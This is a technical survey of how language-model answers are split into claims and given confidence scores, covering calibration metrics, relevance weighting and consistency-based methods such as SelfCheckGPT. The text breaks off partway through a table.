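# Confidence scores for single claims in language-model answers, and their weighting by relevance

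## What a confidence score for a single claim is

A claim-level confidence score is a number from 0 to 1 that estimates how likely one short statement in a language model's answer is to be true. Large language models, the programs behind ChatGPT and similar assistants, write by predicting text one piece at a time, and they can produce false sentences as fluently as true ones, which researchers call hallucination. Looking up every statement would catch much of it, but that is slow and expensive, and some statements have no good source at hand. A confidence score is cheaper because it is computed from the model's own behaviour, without a reference work. It helps a reader or another program find the statements that are more likely to be false.

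A one-word answer makes a single claim, but an answer of several sentences makes many and is seldom right or wrong as a whole. *FActScore* (Min, Krishna and colleagues, 2023) counted 4.4 pieces of information in the average ChatGPT sentence and found that 40% of the sentences mixed pieces that Wikipedia supports with pieces that it doesn't. A single verdict on such text is either too strict or too lenient. If one error fails the answer, a biography with two thirds of its facts right gets the same zero as one with a tenth right. Long answers would also often fail even if each claim were likely to be true. An answer with 20 claims, each with an independent 95% chance of being true, is free of error only about 36% of the time. If the verdict is lenient, errors can go unnoticed. *Trust Before Fusion* (2026), a study of systems that draw on polluted sources, warns that whole-answer scoring rewards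 an answer for being on topic and can hide a wrong year or a swapped name.

Counting errors per claim and per response can give different rankings of models. In a chart OpenAI published on ChatGPT traffic with browsing switched on, 12.7% of o3's claims were incorrect, against 12.9% of GPT-4o's. But 22.0% of o3's responses contained at least one major incorrect claim, against 20.6% of GPT-4o's. The gaps are small, and length probably explains the reversal, since o3's responses also contained more correct claims (7.7 on average against 6.8) and so had more room for a mistake. The choice of count can also affect how large an improvement looks. According to OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-5.4*, that model's individual claims were 33% less likely to be false than those of GPT-5.2, while its full responses were only 18% less likely to contain any error. Both figures come from prompts on which users had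 flagged factual errors.

### Splitting an answer and checking the parts

Scoring by claim starts with decomposition, in which a language model usually splits an answer into its claims. A claim is one short statement that can be true or false by itself; papers also call it an atomic fact or a subclaim. A second step labels each claim by checking it against an outside source, and researchers later compare confidence scores with these labels.

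FActScore set the pattern. Min and colleagues picked 183 people who have Wikipedia pages and asked three systems for a biography of each. InstructGPT, an early OpenAI model, split every biography into short statements with one piece of information apiece, and human annotators corrected the split. Other annotators then went through the statements. If a statement clearly had nothing to do with the prompt, they marked it Irrelevant. Otherwise they looked in the English Wikipedia and marked it Supported or Not-supported. For an answer $y$ with the list of claims $A_y$, and a knowledge source $C$, the score is the supported share:

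$$f(y) = \frac{1}{|A_y|}\sum_{a \in A_y} \mathbb{1}[a \text{ is supported by } C]$$

A system's FActScore is the average of $f(y)$ over the prompts it answered. In early 2023, InstructGPT scored 42.5%, ChatGPT 58.3%, and PerplexityAI, which had a search engine, 71.5%. Because human checking cost $4 per biography, Min and colleagues also built an automatic version, in which a program fetches Wikipedia passages and a language model classifies each claim as supported by them or not.

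The formula assumes that nobody can reasonably dispute whether the source supports a claim, that every claim weighs the same, and that the source doesn't contradict itself. Because of the second assumption, an irrelevant claim lowers the score as much as a false one. Annotators marked 50.0% of ChatGPT's output Supported, 27.5% Not-supported and 8.3% Irrelevant (the remainder is prompts that ChatGPT declined). The published score of 58.3% is 50.0 divided by the sum of all three, so irrelevant claims stay in the denominator. This penalty is appropriate for irrelevant claims that depend on an earlier unsupported claim, but others are merely off topic.

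Biographies suit this procedure because Wikipedia covers people well. For other subjects, Wei and colleagues (2024) built SAFE, the Search-Augmented Factuality Evaluator, which uses Google Search instead of Wikipedia. As *VERISCORE* (Song, Kim and Iyyer, 2024) describes it, SAFE first splits an answer into claims with a prompt almost identical to FActScore's. A language model then rewrites each claim to remove vague references, because a search can't resolve a word like "he". A relevance check removes claims that don't seem worth checking. For each remaining claim, a model runs five searches, refining the query after reading each set of results and keeping the top three results each time. A model then decides whether this evidence supports the claim. The relevance check is the least reliable step. When Song and colleagues ran SAFE's extraction on five texts, the check removed 11% of 211 claims,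 and 58% of the removed claims were relevant.

VeriScore is designed around the observation that much of a long answer can't be checked. Advice, opinions and comparisons (such as "like a superhero cape", for a plant pigment) aren't verifiable claims, and neither FActScore nor SAFE filters them out well. VeriScore keeps only verifiable claims, each describing a single event or state with the details of time and place needed to identify it. The model that extracts the claims is given each sentence with up to three sentences before it and one after it, so it can replace pronouns with what they refer to during extraction. Each claim is then used as a search query, and a model reads up to ten results and labels the claim "supported" or "unsupported". Three human raters compared VeriScore's claim lists with SAFE's and preferred SAFE's in only 26 of 360 judgements.

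"Unsupported" is a weaker label than "false", though. When Song and colleagues had people check 320 claims against search results, the results supported 55% of the claims, contradicted 2.8%, and left about 42% open. Most claims that VeriScore labels unsupported are therefore ones the search didn't settle. Some would be hard for anyone to settle from a page of search results. For example, it may be easy to confirm that a fighter won a championship and has a strong reputation, but hard to confirm that the victory "solidified" that reputation.

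VeriScore also changes the score for a whole answer. Scoring by the share of supported claims alone rewards a model for writing very little, so VeriScore combines that share, $P$, with a measure of quantity, $R = \min(S/K, 1)$. Here $S$ is the number of supported claims and $K$ is the median number of claims that all the tested models produced on that kind of task. The combined score is $2PR/(P+R)$. For one set of prompts, $K$ was 32, so an answer with 20 claims, 16 of them supported, has $P = 0.8$, $R = 0.5$ and a combined score of about 0.62. *Only Say What You Know* (2026) uses VeriScore as its main measure, with GPT-5 as the underlying model.

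Claimify, from Metropolitansky and Larson (2025), in *Towards Effective Extraction and Evaluation of Factual Claims*, concentrates on making each claim understandable alone. Their example is a sentence about a podcast on electric vehicles in which a guest, John Smith, argues for government regulations. The extracted claim "John Smith supports government regulations" reads perfectly well, but a search may turn up his opposition to regulating some other industry, and the checker will then wrongly reject it. Claimify works sentence by sentence in three stages:

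1. Selection: a language model drops sentences with nothing verifiable in them and trims unverifiable parts from the rest.
2. Disambiguation: the model looks for words or constructions with more than one reading. If the question and the surrounding text settle the reading, it rewrites the sentence. If they don't, it discards the whole sentence, even where other parts are clear.
3. Decomposition: the model splits the remaining sentence into standalone claims and puts whatever it inferred from context in square brackets, as in "John [a celebrity] has called for peace [in the Middle East]".

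On 396 answers from Microsoft's Copilot, the source text entailed 99.0% of the claims Claimify extracted and 99.2% of those VeriScore extracted, meaning that if the text is true, those claims must be true as well. Claimify's claims covered 87.6% of the verifiable details in the sentences, while VeriScore's covered only 56.1%. Claimify's inventors ran this test themselves, on one dataset, but the gap in coverage is large.

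None of these procedures specifies how finely to split text into claims. "California and New York implemented a plastic bag ban" contains two claims, but Metropolitansky and Larson point out that one could also extract "California exists". In their entailment test, VeriScore's extractor contributed 7,420 claims and SAFE's 22,786. *DecMetrics* (2025) notes that different splits of the same text give different factuality scores, because the number of claims is the denominator of the score. In an example from the VeriScore raters, SAFE turned one remark about Longwood House into four overlapping claims: that it is a place, that it is a Napoleonic museum, that it is one of the best such museums, and that it is one of the best in the world. If all four pass and the answer's only other claim is false, the answer scores four fifths, whereas it would score one half if the remark were counted as a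 single claim.

Outright mistakes in splitting seem to be a smaller problem. *VetScore* (2026), which checks answers to veterinary questions, reports a manual review that found problems in 11 of 120 text segments, mostly slight shifts of meaning or incomplete splits. Correcting them hardly changed the scores. *Distill and Align Decomposition for Enhanced Claim Verification* (2026) attributes errors in the finished labels to splitting, missing evidence, debatable reference labels and the checking model's reasoning.

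### Confidence, correctness and relevance

Once an answer is a list of claims, each claim can have three different numbers, which are worth keeping distinct. *Fact-Level Confidence Calibration and Self-Correction* (Yuan, Xu and colleagues, 2024) defines all three.

Correctness is whether the claim is true when checked against an outside source. Graders usually score it 1 or 0, although some give half marks for partial support. It does not depend on the model's confidence in the claim.

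Confidence is an estimate, from 0 to 1, of how likely a claim is to be correct, made without seeing the correctness label. It may come from agreement among repeated answers, from the model's internal probabilities, or from asking the model, as Yuan and colleagues do when they prompt it for a value with two decimal places for each statement. In *Fine-Grained Uncertainty Quantification for Long-Form Language Model Outputs*, Bouchard, Chauhan and colleagues (2026) describe the usual pipeline as decomposing the answer into units, scoring each unit, and then aggregating those scores into one score for the whole answer. A program can also use the claim-level scores directly and flag every claim below some threshold.

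Relevance is how much a claim contributes to answering the question, whether or not the claim is true. Yuan and colleagues used an automatic pipeline of language models to estimate relevance. Whether relevance should change the weight of a claim's confidence is disputed.

An invented example, which later sections will use again, makes the difference concrete. Someone asks a model when the Eiffel Tower opened to the public. The answer makes four claims:

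| Claim | Correctness | Confidence | Relevance |
|---|---|---|---|
| It opened in 1887 | 0 (it was 1889) | 0.6 | 1.0 |
| It stands in Paris | 1 | 1.0 | 0.2 |
| It is made of wrought iron | 1 | 0.9 | 0.1 |
| It is named after Gustave Eiffel | 1 | 0.9 | 0.1 |

The mean confidence is (0.6 + 1.0 + 0.9 + 0.9) / 4 = 0.85. The share of true claims is 3/4 = 0.75. Both figures look good even though the answer gave the person who asked the wrong year.

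### Ranking and calibration

One answer with four claims isn't enough to judge a scoring method. A claim with confidence 0.6 is either true or false, and neither outcome shows that 0.6 was wrong. Judging the method requires a large collection of labelled claims, and there are two separate things to check in it.

Calibration is how closely stated confidence matches the actual frequency of correct predictions. *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks* (Guo, Pleiss and colleagues, 2017) gives the standard example of a calibrated model, which makes 100 predictions with confidence 0.8 and gets 80 of them right. Ranking is whether true claims tend to score higher than false ones, regardless of the scores' actual values. Guo and colleagues worked with image and document classifiers, but their calibration measure also works for claims if each claim counts as one prediction. *Atomic Calibration of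 LLMs in Long-Form Generations* (2024) applies it this way, along with the two other measures below.

In an invented example of ten claims, five have confidence 0.9, and four of those are true. The other five have confidence 0.4, and one of those is true.

The expected calibration error (ECE) sorts $n$ claims into $M$ bins by confidence and compares, within each bin $B_m$, the share of true claims with the mean confidence:

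$$\text{ECE} = \sum_{m=1}^{M} \frac{|B_m|}{n}\,\bigl|\text{acc}(B_m) - \text{conf}(B_m)\bigr|$$

Here the upper bin has an accuracy of 0.8 and a confidence of 0.9, a gap of 0.1. The lower bin has an accuracy of 0.2 and a confidence of 0.4, a gap of 0.2. Each bin holds half the claims, so the ECE is 0.05 + 0.10 = 0.15, where 0 would be a perfect score.

The Brier score needs no bins. It is the mean squared distance between each confidence $\hat{p}_i$ and the label $y_i$, which is 1 for a true claim and 0 for a false one:

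$$\text{Brier} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} (\hat{p}_i - y_i)^2$$

A true claim scored at 0.9 adds 0.01 to the sum and a false one adds 0.81, so confident errors raise the sum sharply. A true claim scored at 0.4 adds 0.36 and a false one adds 0.16. The total for the ten claims is 1.85, so the Brier score, for which lower is also better, is 0.185.

AUROC (the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve) measures ranking. It is the chance that a randomly chosen true claim has a higher score than a randomly chosen false one, with ties counting half. For example, five true and five false claims make 25 pairs of one true and one false claim. If the true claim scores higher in 16 pairs, ties in 8 and scores lower in 1, AUROC is (16 + 8/2) / 25 = 0.80. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect ordering gives 1.

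Changing the numbers on the same ten claims pulls the measures apart:

| Confidence given to the two groups | ECE | Brier score | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 and 0.4 | 0.15 | 0.185 | 0.80 |
| 0.8 and 0.2 | 0 | 0.16 | 0.80 |
| 0.5 and 0.5 | 0 | 0.25 | 0.50 |

The scores in the second row are perfectly calibrated, unlike those in the first, but the AUROC is the same because the order of the claims hasn't changed. In the third row, every claim gets a score of 0.5. This is perfectly calibrated because half the claims are true, but it doesn't help distinguish true claims from false ones. *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation* (2026) describes this weakness of ECE and notes that the Brier score doesn't have it, because only the true frequencies minimise the Brier score.

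According to the same paper, ranking is less useful than calibration once a system is in service. That seems too general, because which one matters more depends on what the scores are for. A program that deletes the two lowest-scoring claims from every answer only needs the scores to put the claims in the right order. But if a person reads "80% likely" next to a claim and acts on it, about 80% of the claims with that score need to be true.

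## Three views on what should be scored

Calibration and ranking both compare a list of confidences with a list of labels, so researchers have to decide what each entry stands for. Some give each answer a single score. Others score each claim and count all claims equally, and a third group gives more weight to the claims that bear on the question. The choice matters a lot for an answer like the one about the Eiffel Tower, in which three of the four claims are true but the one the person needed is wrong.

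### One score for the whole answer

The main argument for a single score is that people often have a single decision to make, whether to use an answer or look for another one. A list of twenty claim scores doesn't settle that until some rule combines them into one number. Huang, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Calibrating Long-form Generations from Large Language Models*, built a system around this kind of decision. A small open model, Llama-2-13b, tries each question first. If it is confident enough that its answer reaches a required quality, the answer stands. Otherwise the question goes to GPT-4, which is better but costs money per use. An operator can choose how many questions to pay for by moving the confidence threshold.

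An answer also has qualities that its individual claims lack. A list of ten correct cities is a poor answer if thirty cities fit the question, even though every claim is true. Huang and colleagues therefore count coherence, helpfulness, relevance and factual accuracy as parts of correctness, and they object that factuality measures such as FActScore may neglect relevance to the question.

Claims also depend on one another. *VeriFact* (2025) reports a manual analysis of 451 statements that SAFE's extractor took from answers to 14 real user prompts. Some statements were incomplete, for instance because the extractor dropped a condition or one side of a comparison. Elsewhere the extractor missed relations between sentences, such as the order of two events or a causal link. In an invented example, an answer correctly says that a factory closed and that the town's population fell, but wrongly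 says that the closure caused the fall. If the extractor lists only the two events, both claims pass. *VeriFact* improves the extraction, but these errors are also a reason to judge the answer as a whole. Readers notice such relations too. Mei, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *U-Lens*, asked 12 people to mark whatever seemed doubtful in long answers. One wondered how something observed in 1054 could have been "first detected" in 1968, a doubt that neither sentence would raise alone.

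Mistakes can also spread from one sentence to the next, because a model generates each sentence based on what it has already written. The method in *IUQ* (2026) is designed to account for this when scoring a claim. It starts with the share of sampled answers that entail the claim, then adjusts that share according to how far the preceding claims conflict with the model's knowledge.

Finally, splitting a statement into parts takes time and can introduce errors. *MiniCheck* (2024), a study of programs that check text against a document, compared checking each statement whole with checking its parts, usually two to four. GPT-4's accuracy hardly changed, smaller checkers gave mixed results, and splitting multiplied time and cost by two to four. *The Alignment Bottleneck in Decomposition-Based Claim Verification* (2026) found that splitting raised F1, which combines precision and recall, by about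 0.06 on one dataset when every part came with its own evidence. The gain disappeared when the checker saw the same evidence for every part. On another dataset, where the parts had no matching evidence, splitting lowered F1 by about 0.07. *Think Right, Not More* (2025), a study of numerical claims, also found that splitting hurt performance, mainly because some sub-questions concerned side issues and the model's reasoning followed them. These studies all measured fact-checking against evidence, so they don't show how much splitting would harm a confidence score, which doesn't use evidence.

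### Grading the whole answer on a scale

Huang and colleagues point out that a single confidence score for a long answer is ambiguous. A confidence of 0.7 might mean a 70% chance that the answer is completely correct, or it might mean certainty that the answer is 70% correct. They remove the ambiguity by replacing the number with a probability distribution over levels of quality. For example, a model might assign a 20% chance to its answer deserving 3 out of 5, 70% to 4 and 10% to 5. They also treat correctness as a distribution, because graders disagree about long answers.

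To measure correctness, Huang and colleagues had GPT-4 grade each answer from 0 to 5 using a reference answer, then rescaled the grades to run from 0 to 1. They repeated the grading three times for ASQA, a set of ambiguous factual questions, and for ELI5, a set of requests for simple explanations from Reddit. The share of gradings at each level is the correctness distribution, $P_T$. Under the ASQA rubric, a 5 means the answer fully addresses the question and all its facts are accurate and relevant. A 0 means the answer is completely wrong or completely off topic, so relevance is already part of the grade. GPT-4's grades followed human ones fairly well. On 75 answers from each dataset, their correlation with the average of three human graders was 0.76 for ASQA and 0.72 for ELI5. Simpler automatic measures, which look for the content of the reference answer, reached 0.48 and 0.43.

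The confidence distribution comes from the model that wrote the answer, by one of two methods:

- Continuous self-evaluation: the model grades its own answer ten times, with much the same rubric but no reference answer.
- Pairwise self-consistency: the model writes ten answers to the same question, and a program measures how similar the first one is to each of the other nine.

With either method, the confidence at quality level $s$ is the share of the $N$ results $r_j$ that land on that level:

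$$P_C(s) = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{j=1}^{N} \mathbb{1}[r_j = s]$$

In one example, the model listed seven places when asked which cities and municipalities are in Basilan, a province of the Philippines. Of the nine similarity scores, one was closest to 0.6, seven to 0.8 and one to 1.0, so the confidences at those levels were 0.11, 0.78 and 0.11. The answer's actual score was 83.3%, which also belongs at the 0.8 level. The method fails when a model repeats the same mistake. On a question about mailing-list software, the model named nearly the same set of email marketing services each time. The resulting confidence in a perfect answer was 0.78, but none of the services was on the reference list.

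The measure of similarity varies by dataset. For ASQA, a program picks out the factual claims in the first answer, and a language model checks which of them also appear in the other answer. The similarity is the share that do. So even this whole-answer method checks individual claims, although it keeps only the overall share.

Three measures then compare confidence with correctness. ECE-M extends the expected calibration error to several levels of quality. If $h(A,s)$ is the model's confidence that answer $A$ has quality $s$, and $Y$ is the quality it really has, then

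$$\text{ECE-M} = \sum_{s} \Pr(Y=s)\;\mathbb{E}\Bigl[\bigl|\Pr(Y=s \mid h(A,s)) - h(A,s)\bigr|\Bigr]$$

Suppose the model gives each of 100 answers a 30% chance of being at level 0.8. If about 30 of them are at that level, the gap between the predicted and actual share is close to zero. ECE-M averages these gaps within each level and weights the levels by how often they occur.

ECE-M treats the levels as unrelated categories, so it doesn't distinguish a near miss from a large one. Huang and colleagues capture this difference by correlating each answer's mean confidence, $\sum_s P_C(s)\,s$, with its mean correctness, $\sum_s P_T(s)\,s$, across the dataset.

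Selective F1 measures how well the confidences pick out good answers. A program keeps an answer if the model is confident enough, at threshold $\tau_c$, that its quality is at least $\tau_s$:

$$\sum_{s \ge \tau_s} P_C(s) \ge \tau_c$$

Precision $P$ is the share of kept answers that are good enough, recall $R$ is the share of good-enough answers that the program keeps, and selective F1 is $2PR/(P+R)$.

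Suppose GPT-4 grades the Eiffel Tower answer 1, 1 and 2 because the answer misses the main point, while the model grades its own answer 4 eight times and 5 twice. The mean correctness is 0.27 and the mean confidence is 0.84. With $\tau_s = 0.8$ and $\tau_c = 0.7$, the program keeps this bad answer because all of the confidence is at 0.8 or above.

Each measure can mislead by itself. One baseline in the paper, which uses the probability of the generated text, gives almost every long answer the lowest confidence level. Its ECE-M on ASQA was 28.2%, slightly better than the 29.0% of continuous self-evaluation, but its correlation was only 0.7% and its selective F1 was zero. Selective F1 can mislead in a different way, because it rewards a model for writing many good answers. GPT-3.5 had the highest selective F1 of the five models on ASQA but the worst ECE-M and correlation.

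Averaged over the five models, self-consistency worked best on ASQA, with an ECE-M of 18.3% and a correlation of 46.8%. Self-evaluation was far better calibrated on news summaries (an ECE-M of 15.2% against 64.5%). Huang and colleagues suggest that agreement is easier to measure between factual answers than between open-ended ones.

### Scoring every claim equally

Critics of a single score usually object that it can't show where an error is. *Reconsidering LLM Uncertainty Estimation Methods in the Wild* (2025) calls such a score for a long answer "both impractical and undesirable" because it doesn't capture whether the individual claims are correct. *SpanUQ* (2026), which estimates uncertainty for separate stretches of text, argues that a low score for the whole answer leaves the user to recheck or discard everything, while local scores let the user check only the low-confidence claims.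 A program can also combine the high-confidence claims from several drafts into a new answer. *Atomic Calibration of LLMs in Long-Form Generations* points out that this doesn't require a score for the whole answer.

Judging claims together can also hide a false one among true ones. *CREDENCE* (2026) describes a three-part statement where the evidence strongly supports two parts but contradicts the third. A model that judges the whole statement in one pass may miss the contradiction and call the statement supported. In one example, the part that mattered was the direction in which certain neurons degenerate, and the model reached the right verdict once it judged that part separately.

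*Atomic Calibration of LLMs in Long-Form Generations* defines calibration for claims formally. Let $c_i$ be a claim, $y_i$ its label (1 if true, 0 if false) and $f(c_i)$ the confidence that it is true. A model is calibrated at the level of claims if, for every confidence $\beta$ between 0 and 1,

$$\Pr\bigl(y_i = 1 \mid f(c_i) = \beta\bigr) = \beta$$

As in FActScore, an answer's overall correctness is the mean of its claim labels. Its overall confidence is the mean of its claim confidences, so every claim has the same weight in both.

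These means can look right when the claim scores are wrong. Suppose an answer has one true claim with a confidence of 0.2 and one false claim with a confidence of 0.8. The whole-answer score is the mean confidence, 0.5, which exactly matches the fraction of claims that are true. But anyone who used the claim scores would distrust the true claim and believe the false one.

The approach goes back at least to *LitCab* (2023), which split paragraphs into claims and computed each claim's confidence from the probabilities of the matching words. GPT-4 then judged whether Wikipedia passages supported each claim. *An Analysis of Training-Free Self-Reported Confidence in Language Models* (2026) uses a simpler procedure. The model writes separate claims and, in the same response, gives each one a confidence that does not take relevance into account.

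Leaving relevance out keeps confidence scores easy to interpret, because 0.8 means the same thing for every question and reader. Graders can also check truth against a source, whereas relevance depends partly on what the person wanted to know. Splitting errors had little effect in *VetScore*, where repairing them changed the combined scores by only 0.006 on average across all the segments reviewed.

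It is less clear whether readers make good use of being shown which parts of an answer are doubtful. *Facilitating Human-LLM Collaboration through Factuality Scores and Source Attributions* (2024) compared three ways of showing scores for parts of an answer: colouring all the text by score, colouring only the low-scoring parts, and printing the numbers. The study's design strategies significantly affected people's ratings of how far they trusted the answer and how easy it was to validate, but better ratings don't necessarily mean that people made better decisions.

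Villavicencio, Pan and Wang (2026), in *Not All Uncertainty Is Equal*, studied how displays of uncertainty affect behaviour. They gave 192 people eight hard medical questions with answers from a language model, half of them wrong. Participants saw either no uncertainty display, one score for the whole answer, a score for each reasoning step, or shading on individual words. Word shading made people agree with the model more often, and step scores made them check fewer outside sources. None of the displays reliably improved accuracy. The comparison is slightly confounded because each level of detail used a different method to compute and draw uncertainty. Words and reasoning steps also aren't quite the same as claims. Still, the results show that more detail doesn't guarantee more caution. *SpanUQ* warns that readers may also take unmarked text as verified when nobody has checked it.

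### Weighting each claim by its relevance

If all claims count equally, a model can raise its average by surrounding a doubtful main claim with safe background. The Eiffel Tower answer gets its 0.75 this way, but a teacher would be unlikely to give it three quarters of the points. *Judge Like Human Examiners* (2026) divides the marking of a long answer into points, as in an exam, and weights critical points 3, moderate points 2 and minor points 1. If the opening year were critical and the other three claims minor, the Eiffel Tower answer would get 3 out of 6.

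Weight also matters to readers for a practical reason: they can't check everything. Mei and colleagues built a system that ranks the doubtful parts of an answer by priority and explains why each might need attention. In a test with 18 people who could check only a limited amount, the system made verification more efficient than plain confidence cues did and helped people direct their effort better. The system also suggested what to do about each doubt, so the improvement can't be attributed to the ranking alone.

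Yuan and colleagues bring relevance into calibration itself. They argue that a response may contain facts that are correct but have little to do with the question, so that correctness alone is the wrong target for confidence. Their framework has four steps:

1. Extraction. A strong language model such as GPT-4 splits answer $i$ into $M_i$ claims.
2. Judging correctness and relevance. Each claim $j$ gets a correctness score, $\text{corr}_i^j$, from a language model that can use a search engine and reference answers. It also gets a relevance score, $\text{rel}_i^j$. In the experiments, Yuan and colleagues used SAFE for this step.
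3. Estimating confidence. Each claim gets a confidence, $\text{conf}_i^j$, from the model under test. This can be a stated number, the probability the model assigns to "True" when it judges the claim, or the agreement among several sampled answers.
4. Measuring calibration. The claim scores become two numbers per answer, a target and a confidence, and the calibration error is the gap between them over many answers.

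The target for an answer is the mean of correctness times relevance over its claims, while its confidence is the plain mean:

$$\text{corr}_i = \frac{1}{M_i}\sum_{j=1}^{M_i} \text{corr}_i^j \times \text{rel}_i^j, \qquad \text{conf}_i = \frac{1}{M_i}\sum_{j=1}^{M_i} \text{conf}_i^j$$

For the Eiffel Tower answer, the false year contributes 0 × 1.0 = 0 and the true claims contribute 0.2, 0.1 and 0.1. The target is 0.4 / 4 = 0.10, against a confidence of 0.85. With equal weights the target was 0.75, so relevance has turned a gap of 0.10 into one of 0.75. (Even with the right year the target would be only 0.35, which the discussion of relevance weighting takes up later.)

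The fact-level expected calibration error (F-ECE) sorts the $N$ answers into $B$ bins by $\text{conf}_i$. Within each bin $B_k$ it compares the average target with the average confidence:

$$\text{F-ECE} = \sum_{k=1}^{B} \frac{|B_k|}{N}\,\bigl|\text{corr}^k_{\text{avg}} - \text{conf}^k_{\text{avg}}\bigr|$$

The paper's sum runs from $n = 1$ to $N$, which looks like a slip, since the terms belong to bins. The items in the bins are answers, despite the name. Suppose a second answer says only that the tower opened in 1889, with a confidence of 0.85. That claim is true and fully relevant, so its target is 1.0. Both answers fall in the bin from 0.8 to 0.9, where the average target is (0.10 + 1.0) / 2 = 0.55 and the average confidence is 0.85. If these are the only two answers, F-ECE is 0.30.

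F-ECE compares confidence with a mixture of truth and relevance, so it matters whether the model is told to consider relevance. Judging by the prompt in the paper's Appendix C, it probably isn't. The model has to indicate "how confident you are in the accuracy of the STATEMENT when answering the QUESTION". It is given the question and the full response, and "when answering the QUESTION" might hint at relevance, but the instruction names only accuracy. The prompt also has a placeholder for a scoring criterion, which may have mentioned relevance, but the appendix doesn't print its text. The appendix has no prompt for judging relevance either. In their self-evaluation prompt, by contrast, Huang and colleagues instruct the model to assess both factual accuracy and relevance to the question, which matches the rubric that GPT-4 used for the target.

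There are other ways to decide which claims matter. In *MAD-Fact* (2025), several strong models answer the same question, a program merges claims with the same meaning, and a claim gets more weight when more models mention it. *AGSC* (2026) groups the parts of an answer by theme and gives more weight to the dominant themes. This weighting doesn't measure relevance to the question, so if an answer is mostly background, the background would get most of the weight.

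In *Linguistic Calibration of Long-Form Generations*, Band, Li and colleagues (2024) call a model calibrated if people who read its answers can make calibrated predictions about related questions. Their training rewards answers that help readers do this, which can include phrases such as "I estimate a 30% chance of...". They don't use claim weights. A claim matters to the extent that it changes what a reader would predict.

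### Where the views part

Scoring single claims only makes sense if the model's behaviour differs between the true and false claims in an answer. *DECK* (2026), which classifies hallucinations by how consistent and how confident the model is, names two obstacles. To measure agreement, a program has to find the same claim in other sampled answers, which may paraphrase it or put it in a different place. To use the model's probabilities, the program has to decide which words express the claim, and these can vary between answers. *DECK* tested only short answers with one claim each and leaves both problems open. Whole-answer scoring can avoid them, although the similarity measure that Huang and colleagues chose for ASQA also has to match claims between answers.

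If claim scores are informative, their average might also predict an answer's quality better than a single score for the whole answer does. Splitting the answer into claims would then be worth the extra work even for someone who only wants to accept or reject it. If the average does no better, the case for claim scores depends on whether they can locate errors. Bouchard and colleagues note that a whole-answer score can't locate errors, even when it is competitive as an overall estimate, and it gives a program no basis for removing the doubtful claims.

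Researchers disagree about where to apply relevance. Huang and colleagues include it in both the grade and the model's instructions for grading itself. Yuan and colleagues multiply the target by relevance but leave relevance out of the average confidence. Relevance could also weight both correctness and confidence, so that a peripheral claim counts for little in each. Or a program could keep relevance out of the scores and use it only to decide which doubtful claims a reader sees first. A confidence of 0.8 would then still refer to the chance that the claim is true.

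## Confidence from agreement among sampled answers

Each claim needs a confidence score, whether claims are weighted equally or by relevance. One way to get this score uses only the model's text output. It works because language models tend to give the same answer repeatedly when they have learned a fact and different answers when they fabricate one. A model asked ten times where the Eiffel Tower is will probably answer Paris every time, but if asked ten times which prizes an obscure engineer has won, it may name a different prize each time.

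A model's answers to the same question can differ because it picks each piece of text partly at random. A setting called temperature controls how random the choice is. At temperature 0 the model always picks the most likely continuation, while at temperature 1 it picks each continuation with the probability it assigns to it. To score an answer, a program sends the model the same question several more times at a temperature above 0 and measures how much the new answers agree with each claim in the first one. The program doesn't need access to the model's internals, so the method also works for models that companies offer only as an online service.

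### From sentences to claims

Manakul, Liusie and Gales (2023) first used the idea on sentences in *SelfCheckGPT*. They had GPT-3 write 238 Wikipedia-style passages, mostly about people, and sampled 20 more passages on each subject. Human annotators checked the 1,908 sentences in the original passages and found errors in 73% of them. They compared five ways to measure agreement between a sentence and the samples. The figures below are areas under the precision-recall curve for finding sentences with errors, where guessing scores 73.0 and a perfect method scores 100.

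| How a program compares the sentence with the samples | Score |
|---|---|
| Similarity in meaning to the closest sentence in each sample | 82.0 |
| Multiple-choice questions about the sentence, which another program answers from each sample | 84.3 |
| How rarely the sentence's least common word occurs in the samples | 85.6 |
| How strongly each sample contradicts the sentence, according to an NLI model | 92.5 |
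| A language model's yes-or-no verdict on whether each sample supports the sentence | 93.4 |

Even counting words did much better than guessing. The last method was the most accurate but took a lot of computation, so Manakul and colleagues suggest the NLI version as the practical choice.

A natural language inference (NLI) model takes two texts and estimates the probabilities that the first entails the second ($p_e$), contradicts it ($p_c$), or does neither (neutral). SelfCheckGPT ignores the neutral probability and scores a sentence by the average of $p_c/(p_e+p_c)$ over the samples. A high score means the sentence is probably false.

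In *LUQ*, Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2024) use $p_e/(p_e+p_c)$ instead. They argue that entailment is a better measure than the absence of contradiction, because a sample may fail to contradict a sentence just by being about something else. This is a good argument, but it doesn't apply to their formula, which leaves out the neutral probability. Without it, the two fractions always add up to 1, so LUQ's score for a sentence against a sample is 1 minus SelfCheckGPT's. The main change is that LUQ averages over scores for every sampled answer against all the others, whereas SelfCheckGPT scores only the first answer. On biographies, this strengthened the correlation between uncertainty and factual errors for all six models tested, from 0.53 to 0.60 for GPT-4 but only from 0.845 to 0.851 for Gemini 1.0 Pro.

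Two variants of LUQ did better still. LUQ-Atomic has ChatGPT split the answer into claims before scoring, so a half-true sentence doesn't get a single score. LUQ-Pair compares each sentence of the answer with a sampled answer one sentence at a time. Bouchard and colleagues later sorted these and other methods into four families and tested them on the same answers.

### Comparing a claim with each sampled answer

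The simplest family works as follows:

1. The model writes the answer to be scored and $m$ further samples.
2. A language model splits the first answer into claims.
3. For each claim $s$ and each sample $y_j$, an NLI model estimates $p_e(y_j, s)$, the probability that the sample entails the claim.
4. The claim's confidence is the mean of these probabilities:

$$c(s) = \frac{1}{m}\sum_{j=1}^{m} p_e(y_j, s)$$

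Suppose that, of ten sampled answers about the Eiffel Tower, six support the claim that it opened in 1887, all ten support its location, nine support its material and nine support its name. If the NLI model returns exactly 1 for support and 0 otherwise, these claims score 0.6, 1.0, 0.9 and 0.9, as in the earlier table. A threshold of 0.7 would flag only the year, which is wrong. But the low score doesn't mean the model would pick the right year if it had to choose, because 1889 would score only 0.4 even if the other four samples all gave it.

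Those four samples contradict the claim. By contrast, the one sample that doesn't support the claim about wrought iron may just not mention what the tower is made of. Silence isn't contradiction, and the usual measures of consistency treat it very differently. Entailment uses $p_e$ alone, non-contradiction uses $1-p_c$, and contrasted entailment is the fraction from LUQ, $p_e/(p_e+p_c)$. Here are invented but plausible outputs of an NLI model:

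| The sample | $p_e$ | Neutral | $p_c$ | Entailment | Non-contradiction | Contrasted entailment |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| supports the claim | 0.96 | 0.03 | 0.01 | 0.96 | 0.99 | 0.99 |
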